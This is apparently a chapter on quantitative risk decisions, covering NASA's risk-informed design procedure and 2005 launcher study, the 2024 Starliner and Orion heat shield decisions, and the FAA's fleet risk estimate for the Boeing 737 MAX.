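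The result also depends on the estimated spread, which is harder to judge than the average. If A's true standard deviation were $100 million, A would exceed $542 million about one time in three, and its commitment should be $584 million, worse than B's. The handbook lists overconfidence among its decision traps because experts' ranges miss the truth more often than the experts expect.

When there are several measures, the team sets the commitments one at a time. For Planet X it starts with schedule, at a tolerance of 3 percent, because a late spacecraft would miss its launch window. If the analysts ran 10,000 simulations, they would set the schedule commitment so that 300 runs missed it, then discard those runs. They would set the cost commitment so that 27 percent of the remaining 9,700 runs missed it, and continue the same way with data and contamination.

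The 27 percent comes from a NASA policy that projects should have a 70 percent chance of meeting both budget and schedule, since 0.97 × 0.73 is about 0.71. After removing the runs that miss a commitment on any of the four measures, about 5,400 of the 10,000 would remain, so each option has only a 54 percent chance of meeting all four commitments, even though each tolerance looks fairly strict.

| | Months to completion | Cost (millions) | Months of data | Chance of contamination | Chance of breaking at least one limit |
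|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 55 | $500 | 6 | 0.1% | |
| Risk tolerance | 3% | 27% | 10% | 15% | |
| 1. Engine, basic instruments | 54 | $576 | 11 | 0.07% | 25% |
| 2. Engine, better instruments | 53 | $881 | 9.9 | 0.08% | 62% |
| 3. Aerocapture, basic instruments | 55 | $413 | 6.8 | 0.10% | 18% |
| 4. Aerocapture, better instruments | 54 | $688 | 4.9 | 0.11% | 57% |

### Deliberation and the record

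In the sixth step, people discuss the results and a decision maker chooses a design. NASA recommends a small group that includes people with opposing interests, because they will look for flaws in one another's preferred options.

The Planet X group first considers Option 4, which falls short of 6 months of data. The group thinks it reasonable to raise the tolerance from 10 to 12 percent, which would bring the option up to 6 months, so it keeps Option 4 for now. It then drops Options 2 and 4 because of cost. To have a 70 percent chance of staying within budget, the project would need $860 million for Option 2 and $650 million for Option 4.

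The handbook gives Option 1 a cost commitment of $576 million, but elsewhere gives it only a 22 percent chance of exceeding $500 million. These figures are inconsistent, because a 22 percent chance would put the commitment, at a tolerance of 27 percent, below $500 million. If the $576 million is right, Option 1 fails the test that eliminated Options 2 and 4, and only Option 3 is left. The group's decision to keep Option 1 is consistent with the 22 percent figure.

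The choice between Options 1 and 3 depends on whether this mission is a good place to test aerocapture. Option 3 is cheaper, and a success would help future missions. But if aerocapture failed, scientists would lose their only near-term chance to study the planet. Option 1 should return more data and is less likely to contaminate the planet.

The chance of breaking at least one limit is a poor guide to this choice because it treats a small overrun and a lost spacecraft as the same kind of failure. Option 3 has the lower chance, 18 percent against 25 percent. Dezfuli and colleagues do not select an option, and no calculation in the example could have determined which to choose.

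The decision maker then writes a report giving the tolerances, the advantages and drawbacks of each serious option, any dissenting opinions and the reasons for the choice. NASA must therefore record its reasoning when it makes the decision, whereas the NRC wrote its record for Davis-Besse a year late. The commitments become the starting point for the project's formal requirements, and managers track the remaining risks as the work proceeds.

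### The 2005 launcher study

NASA made one of its largest design choices before it had this procedure. It planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010 and needed a new way to launch astronauts, first to the International Space Station and later to the Moon. In 2005 its administrator, Michael Griffin, ordered a study focused on existing technology. NASA's *Introduction* to the resulting report adds that Griffin wanted a careful look at a heavy cargo rocket derived from the Shuttle. The 90-day study ran from May to July, according to NASA's *Exploration Systems Architecture Study (ESAS) Final Report*.

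Early on, the team rejected sled launches and air-breathing engines because it judged that the technology was not ready, and fully reusable rockets because it expected too few flights for them to pay for themselves. It also rejected completely new designs because of the budget and schedule. That left versions of the Atlas V and Delta IV, which were already launching satellites, and rockets built from Shuttle parts.

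Risk analysts worked alongside the designers instead of reviewing finished designs (NASA, 2005). They estimated the probabilities of launch failure (loss of mission) and loss of crew for more than 30 concepts. NASA's *Launch Vehicles and Earth Departure Stages* compares the seven most promising concepts and gives their costs as multiples of the chosen launcher's cost.

| Launcher | Loss of mission | Loss of crew | Development cost | Cost per flight |
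|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas V with a new upper stage | 1 in 149 | 1 in 957 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Delta IV with a new upper stage | 1 in 172 | 1 in 1,100 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Atlas with a new 5.4-meter core | 1 in 134 | 1 in 939 | 1.73 | 1.32 |
| Atlas with a new 8-meter core | 1 in 79 | 1 in 614 | 2.36 | 1.71 |
| Four-segment Shuttle booster, Shuttle main engine (chosen) | 1 in 460 | 1 in 2,021 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
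| Five-segment Shuttle booster, one J-2S engine | 1 in 433 | 1 in 1,918 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Five-segment Shuttle booster, four smaller engines | 1 in 182 | 1 in 1,429 | 1.39 | 0.96 |

The chosen rocket would use one of the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters as its first stage and a Shuttle main engine in a new second stage. It had the best safety estimates and the lowest development cost. The team also thought it could fly by the target date of 2011, but considered the Atlas and Delta options high-risk for that date and expected the engines for the five-segment designs to be late.

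Shuttle parts also suited the plans for the Moon. A lunar mission that needed nine launches in 18 weeks would have no time for a postponement, while one that needed two launches would have time for 14. The team therefore wanted a small rocket for the crew and a very large one for cargo. Only a cargo rocket built from Shuttle parts could lift enough, and it could share components with the crew rocket.

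The chosen rocket's advantage in crew safety came entirely from its low estimated failure rate. About 23 percent of its failures would kill the crew, compared with 16 percent for the Atlas V and Delta IV (loss-of-crew probability divided by loss-of-mission probability). If the chosen rocket had failed as often as the Delta IV, its loss-of-crew probability would have been about 1 in 760, higher than the Delta IV's.

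The evidence for such a low failure rate was good but limited. The redesigned boosters NASA introduced after the Challenger accident had flown 176 times without a failure by the spring of 2005. If one booster in 60 failed on average, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures in 176 flights. The second stage was new, and its engine would have to start in flight, which the Shuttle's engines never did. NASA had also badly underestimated the Shuttle's own risk in its early years.

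The difference in crew safety was also modest. Over 60 flights, the chance of losing at least one crew would have been about 3 percent with the new rocket NASA chose and 5 percent with the Delta IV. The Delta IV would have been safer if the new rocket's true risk to the crew had been more than 1.8 times the estimate.

### Objections to the choice

Critics thought NASA had overstated the difficulty of adapting the Atlas and Delta rockets. Satellite Today's *Analysis Shuttle Launch Technology Still Favored for Human Spaceflight* (2006) quoted a June 2004 report recommending that the new crew capsule fit as many launchers as possible. The Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration, called adapting these rockets "a relatively straightforward engineering task".

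The study's engineers disagreed. Both rockets needed new upper stages, and the Atlas also needed changes to its Russian engine that only the manufacturer could make. With a single-engine upper stage, both rockets would climb so steeply that an aborted launch could subject the crew to dangerous deceleration. A more powerful upper stage would have reduced that danger but cost more.

Some of the team's assumptions favored the Shuttle parts. NASA's *Ground Rules and Assumptions* includes a rule that Atlas and Delta rockets carrying crews would need new launch pads. In estimating the Atlas V's development cost, the team assumed that NASA would pay to produce the Russian engine in the United States, although the Air Force already required the manufacturer to provide that capability. Another assumption favored the Atlas and Delta, whose estimated costs left out the expense of closing down Shuttle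 production.

These assumptions mattered because the Delta IV's development cost was only 3 percent higher than the chosen rocket's. NASA's chapter *Cost* attributes much of the recommended plan to cost, but outsiders could not check the estimates closely because the detailed results went into an appendix that NASA classed as procurement-sensitive. The team allowed for cost uncertainty by adding flat reserves of 20 percent for development and 10 percent for operations. Under the 2010 procedure, it would have estimated a range of costs for each launcher and compared the launchers at the same risk tolerance.

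In a question-and-answer sheet, NASA (2015) defended the choice by pointing out that the new system was more than a "ferry" to the space station. This is a fair reply to critics who looked only at the crew rocket, but it also means the case for the rocket depended on a lunar program that had not yet secured its funding.

### What became of the rocket

NASA named the rocket Ares I. In 2006 the agency replaced the original design with one that used a five-segment booster and an upper-stage engine derived from Apollo's J-2. The 2005 study had rejected a very similar design because it would cost 30 percent more to develop and could not be ready by 2011. Readiness by 2011 had been one of the main reasons for choosing the original design, so the change weakened the case for the whole decision.

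A test version of Ares I flew once, in October 2009, with a four-segment booster and a dummy upper stage. By then the program was years behind schedule. In February 2010 President Obama's administration proposed canceling it, and later that year Congress approved a different plan. Ares I never carried a crew, and after the Shuttle's last flight in 2011, American astronauts depended on Russian rockets until 2020.

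An Atlas V did launch astronauts in June 2024. This partly supports the critics, but the capsule was lighter than the one planned in 2005, and the launch came 13 years after the study's target date.

Ares I never flew often enough to test the study's safety estimates, so its cancellation does not show that they were wrong. The study's weakness was in schedule and cost. It treated 2011 as a requirement, which several options failed to meet. If it had instead set a schedule commitment with a stated chance of missing it, managers could have seen how much they were giving up for a date that the chosen rocket might also miss.

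### How NASA's procedure differs from the NRC's

NASA compares several options before it commits to one. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 tests a change that a plant's owner has already chosen.

| | NASA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which option best meets the goals? | Is this change acceptable? |
| Timing | Before a commitment to a design | After the plant has a license |
| Limits | Negotiated for each mission | The same for all plants |
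| Risks calculated | Safety, technical performance, cost and schedule | Core damage and large early releases |
| Who decides | The agency that wants the mission | A regulator independent of the owner |

NASA's approach is better than the NRC's at finding good options. At South Texas, the NRC did not have to consider whether removing insulation from a few of the 53 failing locations would have been better than leaving it all in place. NASA would have expected its team to include that option.

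The NRC's approach protects better against wishful thinking than NASA's. A NASA team sets its own tolerances and can adjust them during the discussion. The Planet X group, for example, considered 12 percent instead of 10. That may be sensible in a single case, but a team that badly wants a mission could keep adjusting. NASA's main safeguard is that senior engineering, safety and medical officials, whose funding does not come from the project, must agree to the risk.

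In 2010 NASA did not yet have general safety limits for its crews. Dezfuli and colleagues wrote that a limit on risk to life was usually difficult to set in advance, and that NASA was developing numerical safety goals, which the NRC already had.

### The current directive and the 2025 guidance

NASA's current directive, *NPR 8000.4C*, requires every level of the agency to use both risk-informed decision making and continuous risk management, which means tracking and reducing risks after a decision. This revision took effect in April 2022, and NASA described its changes as mainly a response to cyber threats. In March 2025 the agency published the first update of its general risk management handbook since 2011. According to NASA's *Updated Handbook Takes a Comprehensive and Integrated Approach to Risk Management* (2025), the new edition defines which managers set the level of acceptable risk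 and how they divide it among NASA's organizations.

Separate guidance from the same month, *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025), deals with safety and mission success. It asks each program to begin with a risk posture, a statement of how much risk to people and to the mission NASA will accept. The risk posture covers the crew, ground staff, the public, property and the environment, on Earth and elsewhere. The builder, which may be a company or another part of NASA, then makes an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the mission is staying within the risk posture. NASA and the builder agree on what evidence will be enough, and NASA reviews the case at the end of each phase.

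The guidance is a template, and its requirements are examples that NASA could adopt in a future directive. It would replace much of the older practice of having builders show that they had followed long lists of technical rules. NASA had already taken a step in this direction in January 2023, when it canceled its separate directive on how to carry out a PRA.

A safety argument is necessary because a few missions cannot confirm that a risk is very small. It also lets builders meet a safety goal in new ways. But builders have a reason to look for evidence that favors their own vehicles, and the agreed level of risk is only as meaningful as the estimates behind it. Much therefore depends on whether the independent NASA reviewers provided for in the guidance have the time and information to challenge the builder's case.

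## Starliner and Orion: flying crews in spacecraft with known defects

NASA wrote its six-step procedure mainly for choosing between designs not yet built. In 2024 it had to make two decisions about capsules that had already had problems in flight. Boeing's Starliner had reached the International Space Station with failing thrusters and leaking helium, and in August NASA decided to bring it home without its two astronauts. Orion, NASA's capsule for flights to the Moon, had lost pieces of its heat shield on Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the same shield design for Artemis II, which would carry four people around the Moon, and to change the capsule's path through the atmosphere instead.

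### Loss-of-crew limits

NASA now limits the loss-of-crew probability for each type of mission. Companies that carry astronauts to the space station have to show a probability of no more than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. The limit for Orion is looser. In 2014 NASA's threshold was about 1 in 75 for a flight around the Moon, where a crew in trouble may be days from home.

Analysts estimate these probabilities before a vehicle carries anyone, and they assume that its parts will behave as they did in testing. Once a part behaves differently in flight, the estimate no longer applies to that vehicle. The limit is still useful for judging the extra danger. If the trip home alone had a 1 in 100 chance of killing the crew, that risk would be nearly three times the limit for a whole space station mission.

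### Starliner's thrusters

After the Shuttle retired, NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing to carry its astronauts to the station. It wanted two different capsules so that a fault in one would not leave the agency without a way to launch people. SpaceX's Crew Dragon began regular flights in 2020, but Boeing's Starliner had problems on both of its uncrewed tests.

*Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), a letter he sent to NASA's staff as administrator, describes Starliner's first two test flights. In December 2019, a clock error made the capsule fire its thrusters far too often. Ten of them stopped working, and the capsule never reached the station. Three thrusters failed on the second test in May 2022. In Isaacman's view, the investigations that followed often stopped at the immediate cause, and sometimes misidentified it or accepted a fault as unexplained.

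Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched to the International Space Station on June 5, 2024, for a stay of 8 to 14 days. As they approached the station, Starliner's computer shut down five of its 28 thrusters. The capsule could no longer move forward, and the crew had only limited control over the direction it pointed. Charlie Precourt, a former Shuttle commander on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said people feared at the time that the capsule could neither dock nor leave orbit under control (Clark, 2025, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). Engineers got four of the five thrusters working again, and Starliner docked.

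Investigators later identified the most probable causes, which SpaceQ (2026) summarizes. Some of the liquid oxidizer, which lets the fuel burn in space, had vaporized before reaching the thrusters. A Teflon part in the oxidizer valves had also squeezed out of shape and restricted the flow. The guidance system added to the strain by commanding so many firings. Helium, which pushes propellant to the thrusters, leaked from seven of the eight manifolds that distribute it, probably because the oxidizer had damaged the seals.

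### Why NASA could not calculate the risk

NASA had less of this information in the summer of 2024, when it was deciding whether to bring the crew home on Starliner or on Crew-9, a Dragon mission due to return in February 2025. To estimate the risk of using Starliner, engineers had to predict how its thrusters would perform from undocking to the deorbit burn, the firing that slows a spacecraft enough to fall out of orbit. They tested thrusters on the ground at White Sands, New Mexico, and built computer models. The Space Review (2024) reported that after weeks of this work, NASA's associate administrator Jim Free said engineers still did not fully understand the physics inside the thrusters.

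Nobody could take Starliner's failed thrusters apart after the flight, because they were on the service module, which separates from the capsule before re-entry and burns up.

The engineers also had to consider common-cause failure, since five thrusters had dropped out during one approach. If two thrusters each fail one time in 100 and their failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if heat linked them as closely as the shared power supply linked the safeguards in the invented chemical plant, both would fail one time in 200, which is over the limit of 1 in 270. Without a reliable model of the thrusters, nobody could say how closely heat linked them.

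Steve Stich, who managed the program for NASA, said he thought the agency would have chosen differently if it could have accurately predicted the thrusters' behavior, according to Astronomy's *NASA announces Boeing Starliner will return to Earth without crew*.

### The decision to bring Starliner home empty

NASA compared the two ways to bring the crew home and treated its own uncertainty as a reason not to use Starliner. It explained on August 24 that "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight, as quoted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Starliner to Perform Uncrewed Return Flight From International Space Station This Week*. By contrast, the NRC had let the Davis-Besse reactor run because nobody could prove that the nozzles were unsafe.

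Waiting for Dragon extended Wilmore and Williams's trip from eight days to nine months. To leave room for them on the return flight, NASA took Zena Cardman and Stephanie Wilson off Crew-9 less than a month before launch. Boeing, which had assured NASA in public and in private that Starliner could carry the crew safely, did not get the crewed landing that its test flight was supposed to provide.

SpaceNews reported that Stich and Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, described the decision as very close. Bowersox became sure only in the final week. He chaired the readiness review, where managers hear and resolve formal dissents, and said afterward that every NASA organization polled had favored returning Starliner without a crew. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, denied that politics played any part.

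All summer, managers had also said that Wilmore and Williams could use Starliner if they had to evacuate the station. This was not necessarily inconsistent, because a risk that is too high when a Dragon seat is available may be well worth taking to escape a fire. Kaplan and Garrick made the same point about acceptable risk in general. But the managers' assurances made the capsule sound safer for an ordinary return than many of NASA's engineers believed it was.

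Starliner's landing in New Mexico in early September looked normal from the ground, but a thruster on the crew module, which carries the astronauts, had failed during the descent. The leading theory is that leftover propellant reacted with carbon dioxide to form a corrosive acid, a different mechanism from the one engineers had spent the summer testing. The failure left one working thruster for that direction of control, and investigators concluded that losing that one too would have killed any crew aboard.

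### What the Starliner investigators found

The program at first investigated itself. In February 2025, NASA chartered an independent team, which finished its 312-page report that November. Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, released it on February 19, 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the report in detail.

The investigators were most critical of the decision to launch. Tests before the 2019 flight had indicated that heat could push the thrusters beyond their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem, and in the investigators' view it misjudged how severe the problem was. The propulsion system also did not meet the requirement to complete the deorbit burn after any two failures. This flaw dated from early in the design, but teams noticed it only while preparing for the crewed launch.

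The report names three root causes, all of them organizational:

- NASA had taken a hands-off approach to Boeing's work, so it knew too little about the capsule it was certifying.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, which allowed the thrusters to operate outside their qualified range.
- NASA managers wanted two successful providers and accepted more risk to get them.

The schedule made the last of these worse. In the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Isaacman counted more than thirty scheduled launch attempts. Witnesses told investigators they believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew.

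NASA could refuse to put its crew on Starliner only because it had a second provider, whose Dragon capsule could carry them instead. Having two providers was a reasonable goal, but NASA was wrong to let it influence judgments about whether Starliner was safe.

Dissent reached the people making the return decision, but staff described hostility toward those who voiced it. The investigators interviewed 66 people, and several of them brought up behavior in meetings without being asked. One recalled yelling. Another said that arguing against the prevailing view felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* adds accounts of people with muted microphones berating safety engineers. The meetings had no published agenda, so staff attended all of them in case the crew's return came up for decision. The investigators could not check every one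 of these memories of a bitter dispute, but their consistency makes them hard to dismiss.

Some staff felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Precourt thought NASA should have ruled out a crewed return from the start and reconsidered only if engineers learned how to keep the failures from recurring. Many people involved believed their task was to find a way to approve a crewed return.

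The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel traced much of the confusion to the fact that NASA had not declared a mishap or a close call after the docking. A declaration would have brought in NASA's safety office and made it clearer whose decision it was. According to Isaacman, concern for the program's reputation influenced the choice not to declare one. The costs were above $200 million, over a hundred times the $2 million threshold for Type A, the most serious class of mishap. He reclassified the flight as Type A, the class that includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia.

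NASA will not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers have understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. Boeing says it has made substantial progress. In June 2026, Spaceflight Now (2026) reported that the launch date of the next flight, a cargo-only mission, was under review because the propulsion problems were still unresolved.

### How Orion's shield cracked

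Orion's heat shield consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a resin filled with silica fibers and tiny glass spheres. The heat of re-entry breaks the resin down into a charred layer that wears away and gases that carry off much of the heat. On the Apollo capsules and Orion's first test flight in 2014, workers had injected Avcoat by hand into each cell of a honeycomb (Marín, *Artemisa II*, 2026). The blocks were cheaper and took about a quarter of the time to apply, but they turned out to be less permeable to gas.

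Orion returned from Artemis I on a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the upper atmosphere, rises again and then makes its final descent. This lets it choose among landing sites over a greater distance. Between the dips the heating eased, but heat already in the Avcoat heat shield kept producing gas. The milder heating also slowed the formation of the porous char that normally lets the gas out. Pressure built up until the Avcoat cracked and pieces of char broke away.

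Engineers had run more than 1,000 ground tests on samples of the material before the flight. But the tests meant to imitate the skip used much higher heating rates than Orion met in flight, so the porous char formed quickly and the gas escaped. Although harsher tests are usually more cautious, these hid the fault. Berger (2026) adds in *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?* that one test in 2019 had hinted at the problem, though NASA officials called the result ambiguous.

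After the flight, engineers ran 121 tests in eight campaigns and cut about 200 samples from the shield. When they reproduced the actual heating of Artemis I in the laboratory, the Avcoat cracked. The best evidence came from the shield itself, where a few areas were permeable and had not cracked or lost char. NASA announced the cause in December 2024. An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former Shuttle flight director, had reviewed the work for three months and agreed with the explanation.

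### The options for Artemis II

The Artemis II heat shield was already built, and NASA's managers considered several alternatives to flying it around the Moon with a crew. They could have flown the crew in low Earth orbit, from which re-entry is gentler, or sent a second uncrewed capsule to the Moon. The most serious alternative was to use the capsule intended for Artemis III, or at least its shield, which was to have more permeable Avcoat.

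Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official who took part in the decision, told Berger that the swap would have required too many changes. The Artemis III capsule had a docking system, for example, and engineers could not add one to the Artemis II capsule. He also cited the schedule, saying "we're trying to get up hill as quickly as we can". Artemis II had already slipped from the end of 2024 to September 2025, partly because of the heat shield.

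NASA chose to keep the heat shield and bring the capsule in more steeply, with a much less pronounced skip. The heating would be somewhat stronger than on Artemis I for a couple of minutes, but the whole exposure would be six or seven minutes shorter. Berger gives a reduction from 14 minutes to 8 and Marín from 20 to 13, probably because they count from different starting points. The steeper entry also reduced the choice of landing sites.

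### Evidence of margin

NASA based its case for flying mainly on having reproduced the fault and on evidence that the capsule could survive it, rather than on a calculated loss-of-crew probability. A crew on Artemis I would have been safe. The layer under the Avcoat can withstand 500 degrees Fahrenheit, and it reached only 160 on that flight. If it started at about 70 degrees, it used about a fifth of the allowable rise, even with the shield damaged.

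Engineers also tested what would happen if they were wrong about Orion's heat shield. They removed the Avcoat from samples of the base structure and exposed the bare material to intense heat for between 10 seconds and 10 minutes, longer than the heating Artemis II would undergo. They concluded that the structure would hold, the crew would survive and the capsule would still land watertight. NASA could not determine what would happen if it was wrong about Starliner's thrusters.

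| | Starliner, August 2024 | Orion, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Could engineers examine the failed parts? | No | Yes |
| Could they predict the fault? | Not reliably | Yes, in ground tests |
| Evidence that a crew would survive if it recurred | Little | Temperatures on Artemis I, later tests of the bare structure |
| Main alternative | Seats on Dragon | The Artemis III shield |
| Price of the alternative | Months in orbit, two astronauts' seats | Redesign work and further delay |

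The tests of the bare structure covered only one way of losing the crew. NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (May 2024) identified others. It warned that debris from the heat shield could damage the parachutes. It also found that three of the four bolts joining the capsule to its service module had melted and eroded more than expected, which could let hot gas in behind the shield. NASA modified the bolts and added insulation around them. Its protection for the parachutes was to prevent large pieces of the shield from breaking off, so their safety depended on the new reentry path working.

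### How NASA answered its critics

For nearly a year and a half after Artemis I, NASA said little about how badly Orion's heat shield was damaged, and the Inspector General published the first close-up images. NASA then withheld the cause until it had finished testing, and it released the independent team's report with heavy redactions. This secrecy harmed NASA's case because engineers outside the agency could not judge its argument without seeing the evidence.

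According to Berger, the Artemis II astronauts were uncomfortable with the plan at first, and the commander, Reid Wiseman, was quite skeptical. The engineers eventually convinced them. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut trained in materials science, sat in on the independent team's meetings in 2024 and still had questions after the meetings ended. He later told Berger that he would be reluctant to fly on Orion.

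On January 8, 2026, Isaacman held a meeting of more than three hours between NASA's engineers and two former astronauts, Olivas and Charles Camarda. He also invited two reporters, including Berger. Isaacman said at the start that he had already accepted the plan, so the meeting was more a test of NASA's explanation than of the decision. The engineers showed data that NASA had not made public, and Olivas changed his mind. NASA had worked on some of his concerns, such as char breaking off very early in the entry, in the 18 months before the meeting.

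Camarda, who had spent two decades working on thermal protection, did not change his mind. He objected to flying what he called "the worst version of that heat shield" and trusting a workaround. His preference for fixing the material is sound engineering, and NASA shared it for later flights. Whether it justified grounding Artemis II depends on how much weight to give the margin tests, and he did not persuade the engineers that those tests were wrong.

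### The Artemis II heat shield

Artemis II splashed down off San Diego on April 10, 2026, after entering the atmosphere at almost 11 kilometers a second. On October 15, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed its early finding that the heat shield performed as expected. Inspectors counted nine places where char had broken off, compared with 103 on Artemis I. NASA estimates that cracking and char loss both fell to about a tenth of the Artemis I level. The area around the bolts showed none of the erosion seen on Artemis I, and the cabin stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that engineers are still testing samples and measuring how much material wore away.

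### Judging a decision by its outcome

A safe landing, like any short record without accidents, is weak evidence about risk. If Artemis II had carried a 1 in 10 risk of killing its crew, they would still have had a 90% chance of returning safely.

The condition of the shield is much better evidence. NASA had predicted that the new path would greatly reduce the cracking. If its explanation had been wrong and the new path had made no difference, inspectors should have found about 100 damaged places again, but they found nine. This supports both the diagnosis and the choice of path. It does not show whether the crew could have survived a much worse failure, because the bare structure under the shield was never tested.

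Starliner landed safely without a crew, and Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip. This is weak evidence that NASA was wrong to keep them in orbit for months, because the capsule would probably have landed safely even if the risk to a crew had been far above NASA's limit. Asked after the landing whether he stood by the decision, Stich said NASA had based it on what it knew at the time, according to Fortune (2024). That is the right standard, and what engineers learned during the descent strengthens his case, since a thruster failed in a part of the spacecraft that had not been their main concern.

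Both astronauts launched on Starliner in June 2024 got home unhurt, but the investigators judged the reasoning behind the launch inadequate. Starliner's problems on its two earlier flights had also caused no injuries, and managers had come to treat them as tolerable. Managers could have learned more by asking how many further failures each flight could have survived.

From Artemis III onward, NASA plans to use a more permeable version of Avcoat in Orion's heat shield. It should vent gas better, but Artemis II flew with a different version, so engineers will again have to rely largely on ground tests to decide whether the new one is ready for a crew.

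## Boeing 737 MAX: estimating crashes across a fleet

NASA's decisions about Starliner and Orion each concerned one spacecraft and its crew, but airline regulators sometimes have to decide whether hundreds of aircraft can keep carrying passengers after a fault appears on one. On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, chose not to ground it while Boeing changed its software, and FAA engineers estimated how many crashes to expect. On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

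### The fault and the first response

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor to measure that angle, so a falsely high reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly on a plane that was flying normally.

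Cost had shaped the design. Daniel Carey, who led the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like older 737s so that airlines could spend less on training. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond when the tail moves without their command. The directive did not mention MCAS, and most pilots learned of the system in mid-November from a Boeing message and the press. Later that month, a Boeing official told the union that a software fix might take about six weeks.

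### The fleet method

The FAA's engineers analyze faults in airliners already in service with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). For a fault that strikes at a constant rate, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives this formula:

expected deaths = failures per flight hour × flight hours per plane per day × days × number of planes × chance that a failure ends in a crash × deaths per person aboard × people aboard.

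The first four inputs give the expected number of failures. Multiplying by the fifth gives the number of crashes, and the last two convert that into the number of deaths. The number of deaths per person aboard can exceed one because it includes deaths on the ground.

Engineers also calculate individual risk, the chance per flight hour that the fault kills a particular passenger. This calculation leaves out the size of the fleet and how long the planes fly with the fault, so a fault on a very common plane can kill many people over the years while adding little to the risk of any one flight.

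The table gives the guideline values for planes that carry 150 people or more. They come from a 2025 draft of the handbook, written to replace the 2011 edition that the FAA used for the MAX.

| Question | Measure | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fault need a mandatory fix? | Expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life | 3 |
| | Individual risk per flight hour | 1 in 10 million |
| How long may planes fly before the fix? | Expected deaths until the fix | 3, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident |
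| | Individual risk per flight hour until the fix | Consider urgent action above 1 in 1 million; no passenger service above 1 in 100,000 |

A panel of FAA managers and engineers, the Corrective Action Review Board, compares the results with these values and decides what to do. The board does not have to follow the guidelines and can weigh other factors and its confidence in the figures, but under the handbook, risk should be the main consideration. Stephen Dickson, the FAA's administrator in 2019, called the agency a "risk-based" organization in testimony printed by the U.S. House of Representatives. The FAA's written procedure allows more judgment than that phrase suggests, although it gives calculated risk more weight than the NRC does.

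### The December 2018 estimate

FAA engineers completed the MAX analysis on December 3, 2018, and a review board in Seattle considered it on December 11. The results became public a year later. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes them. The engineers projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in a fleet of 4,800 planes if Boeing never fixed MCAS. They assumed that the emergency directive was in force and that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake.

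These totals are enough to estimate the other inputs. If each plane flew 10 hours a day for 30 years, the fleet would fly about 526 million hours. Fifteen crashes, at one crash per 100 sensor failures, imply about 1,500 failures, or 2.9 per million flight hours. The rest of the calculation is then

1,500 failures × 0.01 = 15 crashes

15 crashes × 1.05 deaths per person aboard × 184 people = about 2,900 deaths.

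The committee put the life of the fleet at 30 years, which would mean a crash every two years. Good Morning America put it at about 45 years. Both figures could be right if each plane flies for 30 years and Boeing keeps building them for 15. The crashes would then come about three years apart.

### From 15 crashes to a temporary fix

The estimate of 15 crashes is enough to answer only the first of the method's two questions, whether a fix should be mandatory. The expected 2,900 deaths are nearly 1,000 times the guideline, so the MAX clearly needed a mandatory fix, and the FAA had already decided to require one. In slides printed by the U.S. House of Representatives (2020), Boeing's own safety board also classed the fault as a safety issue and judged that a catastrophe was more likely than 1 in a billion per flight.

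The individual risk, by contrast, is about 1 in 33 million per flight hour, which is within the guideline. By that measure, the MAX was not especially dangerous to any one passenger.

The second question was how high the risk was before July 2019, when the FAA expected Boeing to have the fix ready. Most of the 15 projected crashes would have happened in later decades, to planes Boeing had not yet built. The whole projection averaged one crash per 9,600 plane-years, where a plane-year is one plane flying for one year. Given the pace of Boeing's deliveries, an average of about 400 planes would have flown during the seven months until July, for a total of 233 plane-years. The chance of a crash in that time was therefore about 1 in 41, and the expected number of deaths was 4.7.

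The FAA therefore never proposed to accept 15 crashes, and critics who suggest it did are unfair. But 4.7 deaths is above the 2025 guideline of 3, and well above the guideline of 1 for preventing a second catastrophic accident. The fleet would have reached the stricter guideline in about two months, by early February 2019. Even with the FAA's favorable assumption about pilots, the method gave little support for waiting until July.

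### The FAA's account

When members of Congress asked in December 2019 whether the FAA should have grounded the MAX after the first crash, Dickson answered that the agency follows data and had not known the crash's root cause at the time. He later wrote to the committee that the FAA had known about the false sensor reading and MCAS's response to it. By his account, the FAA issued the directive before the risk analysis was complete and had by then decided to require a design change. The estimate therefore gave the board a reason to keep a temporary fix that was already in place.

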